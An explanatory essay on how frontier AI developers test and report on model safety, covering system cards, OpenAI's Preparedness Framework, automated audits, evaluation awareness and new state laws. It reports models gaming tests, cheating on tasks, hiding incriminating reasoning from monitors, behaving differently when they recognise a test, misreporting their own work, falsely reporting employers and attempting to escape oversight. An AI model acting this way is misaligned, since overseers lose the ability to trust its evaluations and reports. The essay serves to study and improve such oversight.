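Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, described this as an apparent breach of promises Google had made to the US government and at international summits. Google published a six-page card three weeks later. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology called it "meager" on X. Kahn and Nolan (2025) report in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that he suspected Google either hadn't finished its tests or was holding back the results until the full release.

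Google denied breaking its commitments. It called the March version a "preview" and said a more detailed report would come with the final one. But the public could use the preview, and Google was offering it widely to US college students, so it had already passed the promotion point.

The longer report appeared in late June. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter accusing Google of "a troubling breach of trust" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). They wanted Google to define deployment as the moment the public gains access, publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and name the outside testers and give the dates of their tests. Google replied that its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, went through rigorous checks, including by the UK's AI Security Institute.

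The testing may therefore have been good, but users had no way to tell for three weeks. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model". Yet the company advertised it as more capable than GPT-4o, for which a safety evaluation had been published. Developers can easily avoid a rule that applies only to frontier models if they decide which models count as frontier.

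### Why system cards became routine

By September 2026, system cards were common enough that people were comparing them. *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) describes a week in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all released models, and notes that most models now come with some mix of test scores, safety evaluations and technical reports. On Hugging Face, by contrast, most authors leave out their models' limits.

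One reason is probably that each card now takes less work. A developer with automated tests can rerun them and describe what changed. For GPT-5.2 in December 2025, OpenAI published an *Update to GPT-5 System Card* and described its safety approach as largely the same as for the two previous versions. OpenAI also needs most of the results to decide whether to release a model, so publishing them takes little extra work. And because only a few companies build frontier models, journalists and lawmakers notice a missing card, as they did in Google's case.

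Some of the material in system cards is included only as a formality. Mowshowitz, the newsletter writer who reviewed Anthropic's Risk Report, reads the cards closely but skips a good deal that he thinks companies include only in case something goes wrong. However, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also lists several unflattering results that OpenAI put among its highlights, which a company treating the card as a formality would have had little reason to do. Both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, and OpenAI found that they had become less resistant to jailbreaks.

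Short schedules still affect the details of system cards. Nineteen days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI corrected its scores on a health test because it had set up the evaluation incorrectly. It had already revised the alignment section to stress that a lack of observed failures doesn't prove the model is reliable. Correcting a card publicly is much better than leaving it wrong, but anyone who chose the model in its first two weeks relied on the original figures. Campsie and colleagues add that companies test different things, or run the same test with different tools and settings, so readers can rarely compare two developers' cards directly.

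### OpenAI's quick tests and deep dives

On April 15, 2025, four days after the Financial Times story, OpenAI published a new version of its frontier safety framework. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Each has a High threshold, which a model may cross only if OpenAI adds strong safeguards before release, and a Critical threshold, which calls for safeguards even during development. The process has four main steps:

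1. Automated tests. Every covered model goes through "Scalable Evaluations", which measure rough stand-ins for a dangerous ability. OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" for each in advance, a score suggesting that the model may have crossed the line.
2. Report. Staff compile the results for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company.
3. Judgment. The group decides that the model has crossed the threshold, decides that it hasn't, or asks for a "Deep Dive". This slower investigation might involve outside evaluators, expert attackers or a laboratory study of whether the model helps people do biology.
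4. Decision. The group makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject. A committee of the board oversees the result.

OpenAI explained in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it chose this design because it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and its tests had to keep up. The design scales assurance to risk, much as Amazon reserves full proof for a few critical components. To be cautious, OpenAI also tries to test with the strongest settings and a version of the model that almost never refuses. It treats the result as a minimum estimate of what the model can do, because users may later find ways to get more out of it.

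OpenAI's testing design is weakest when a model scores below the indicative threshold. The Safety Advisory Group may then recommend no further action, so if the automated tests measure the wrong thing, no one has to examine the model again. OpenAI plans periodic deep dives to check these tests, but its framework sets no schedule for them.

When OpenAI decided that GPT-6 Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, it restricted access to the model inside the company, required the model to pass new alignment tests before internal use, monitored everything it did with tools, and paused work that didn't comply. OpenAI's researchers had to put up with a fairly heavy process for this one model. The company still released it, with further safeguards.

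### Missed dangers and false alarms

The framework calls for tests with "high precision and high recall". Recall is the share of dangerous models that set off an alarm, and precision is the share of alarms that are correct. A developer who moves the indicative threshold usually improves one and worsens the other.

Suppose a company makes 100 releases, five of which have crossed a dangerous threshold. With a high indicative threshold, the automated tests flag four of those five and 10 of the 95 safe releases. With a lower indicative threshold, they flag all five and 30 of the safe releases.

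High threshold: recall 4/5 = 80%, precision 4/14 ≈ 29%

Low threshold: recall 5/5 = 100%, precision 5/35 ≈ 14%

The lower threshold means 21 more deep dives to catch one more dangerous model. If each costs $2 million, including the delay, the total is $42 million. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Taking $100 billion as the harm, the extra deep dives are worthwhile if catching that model lowers the chance of a catastrophe by more than

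$42 million / $100 billion = 0.042%.

On these numbers, a company should tolerate many false alarms. But each delay to a flagship product might cost $100 million instead of $2 million, which would raise the break-even to 2.1%. The company bears nearly all of that cost, while the public would bear most of the harm, so the company is likely to choose a higher threshold than the public would want.

It could also closely examine a few randomly chosen models that passed the automated tests, to estimate how many dangerous ones the tests miss. But if it examined ten and found none over the threshold, as many as a quarter of the models that passed could still be over it.

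Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) describes a "temporarily wider safety margin" in the filters that block dangerous requests. The company accepts that the filters will stop more harmless requests while it works on reducing that number. It is easy to be cautious with filters because the company can loosen them later.

### Automated behavior audits

Tests of dangerous abilities measure what a model can do. Developers also want to know how it behaves when nobody has told it to misbehave, but reading enough conversations to find out takes a very long time. Anthropic's Petri, a free tool released in October 2025, automates most of this work. A person writes a short scenario, and an AI "auditor" acts it out with the model under test, playing the user and inventing the results of any tools the model tries to use. An AI judge then scores the conversation for deception and other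 bad behavior, so people can read the worst cases.

In the first published trial of the testing tool Petri, Anthropic ran 111 scenarios on 14 models and found deception and attempts to escape oversight. Some models also tried to report harmless acts by their supposed employers as wrongdoing, such as dumping clean water into the sea. A human tester might never have tried that scenario. But Petri can find only behavior that its scenarios provoke, and a model may score well because it noticed it was in a simulation.

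OpenAI takes a different approach by replaying real work, which models should find harder to recognize as a test. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. But the same system card reports that Astra is less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which monitors read, so some of the drop in flags could come from misbehavior that was harder to see. Forkast notes that monitors watching only the model's actions worked better on Astra than on Sol, so hidden misbehavior probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

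People can also misjudge what an automated audit finds. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes how its author skimmed some runs that an automated grader had marked as cheating. Claude Fable 5.2's explanations were so convincing that the grader seemed to be wrong. A closer look showed that the grader was right, and that Fable had said its solutions used slightly different numbers from those in its code.

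### Models that recognize tests

A model that recognizes a test might behave more carefully than it otherwise would. OpenAI found more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, where it was already common. Forkast reported that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had seen it in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting.

Anthropic also looks for awareness of being tested inside the model, using tools that read its internal activity. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an AI judge concluded that this awareness had shaped a real choice in 43% of the conversations in Anthropic's automated audit, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gave little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. This is a good objection, because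 a reader can't correct a score without knowing the direction of the error.

In peralice's small experiment, the effect was large and flattering to the model. Fable 5.2 cheated on a task in 34% of runs. When the instructions began with a sentence identifying the task as part of a benchmark, the rate fell to 7%. The previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. This was one task and a few days' work, and peralice calls it tentative. To see what such a model could do to a safety test, suppose it recognizes half the runs as tests:

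0.5 × 34% + 0.5 × 7% ≈ 20%

The developer would report a cheating rate of about 20% for a model that cheats 34% of the time in real use.

Tests can also make a model look worse than it is in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), an OpenAI study, compared how six models behaved in tests and in real use, on long tasks where an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six made the right decision less often in the tests. Telling a model only that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed scores substantially, and the correct purpose and a false one moved them in opposite directions. If a model treats a test as a measure of persistence, it might continue past a warning that would stop it in real use.

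A model's awareness that it is being tested can make it look safer or more dangerous than it is, and developers can't correct for this by adjusting the results by a fixed amount. Comparing test results with real use, as OpenAI has started to do routinely, is a better solution, but it works only after people have begun using the model. It also can't measure the risk of rare disasters, since developers can't wait for one to happen.

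Models may also cheat on capability tests. Before GPT-5.6 Sol's release in June 2026, METR tried to measure how long a software task the model could complete. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one case it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR (2026) reported that its estimate depended heavily on how it counted these attempts, so the test didn't produce a single reliable estimate. A quick automated run that recorded only the score would have hidden the problem.

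### AI judges of safety research

Automated audits depend on AI judges, and some judgments are much harder than spotting a lie. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell good safety research proposals from weaker ones. Experienced researchers compared proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The test kept 92 pairs on which the researchers reported strong confidence. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them on 60% of the pairs, while Baig and colleagues estimated that another experienced researcher would agree on 77%.

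Random guessing would score 50%. With only 92 pairs, the 95% confidence interval around the best model's 60% runs from about 50% to 70%, so the model may have done little better than chance.

A commenter on a post about *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and said that Fable wrote very little and couldn't search the web. More time might improve the work of both. The researchers' preferences could also be wrong, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. Checking whether an agent deleted a file it was told to keep is also far easier than judging a research idea. The result supports keeping people in charge of deciding which dangers to test for and whether the evidence is good enough, but it doesn't justify giving up automated tests.

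### What the law requires

OpenAI's and Google's promises were voluntary when the companies were arguing with their critics in 2025. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, now requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also requires a report on each new frontier model by the time the model is released, and a system card can serve as that report. A three-week delay like Google's would be hard to reconcile with this rule.

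New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Fines for a first violation reach $1 million, at most 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028.

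The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is compulsory. If they sign the code, developers of the most capable models agree to give the EU's AI Office a safety report on each of those models.

Most of this shouldn't be expensive for companies that already publish frameworks and system cards, although the audits will add to the cost. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 under both its own policy and a separate Frontier Compliance Framework and reported the results in one system card, which duplicated some paperwork but not the tests.

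The laws mainly get companies to adopt assurance processes. A regulator can easily check whether a company published a framework, but not whether its tests were any good. A deadline for reporting incidents does nothing about problems the company hasn't noticed, such as the gap in Anthropic's classifiers that lasted eleven months. The Illinois audits could test a company's work itself if auditors get to see enough of it.

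### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* offers a way to describe how much an audit establishes. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels, which depend on what auditors can see and how much they have to take on trust:

- Level 1 matches the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly draw conclusions about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues want this as a minimum for frontier AI.
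- Level 2 gives auditors more confidential information and has them examine risks across the company, including models it uses only internally. This is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- Levels 3 and 4 take progressively less on trust. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither level is feasible yet.

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol seems close to level 1. OpenAI gave METR the final model and a version without its usual safeguards, along with access to the model's raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what METR published. METR's eleven-week assessment at Anthropic was nearer to level 2, though it covered only one risk.

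The labels would help keep readers from treating both as simply "independently tested". They wouldn't improve the tests, and Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could turn into a "checkbox exercise". They propose an official body to inspect the auditors, waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, and ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organizations that assess AI companies and could gain from more auditing, but experience with the Nimrod's independent adviser shows why these precautions matter.

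Auditors can't complete an eleven-week audit before every release when a company publishes a new system card every 15 days. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors periodically conduct deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as how a company makes safety decisions, while automated monitoring tracks the models themselves. A major release or serious incident would trigger a new review. Auditors would list the conditions each finding depends on, and the finding would lapse when those conditions changed. A conclusion about GPT-6 Astra's safeguards, for example, wouldn't automatically apply to GPT-6.2.
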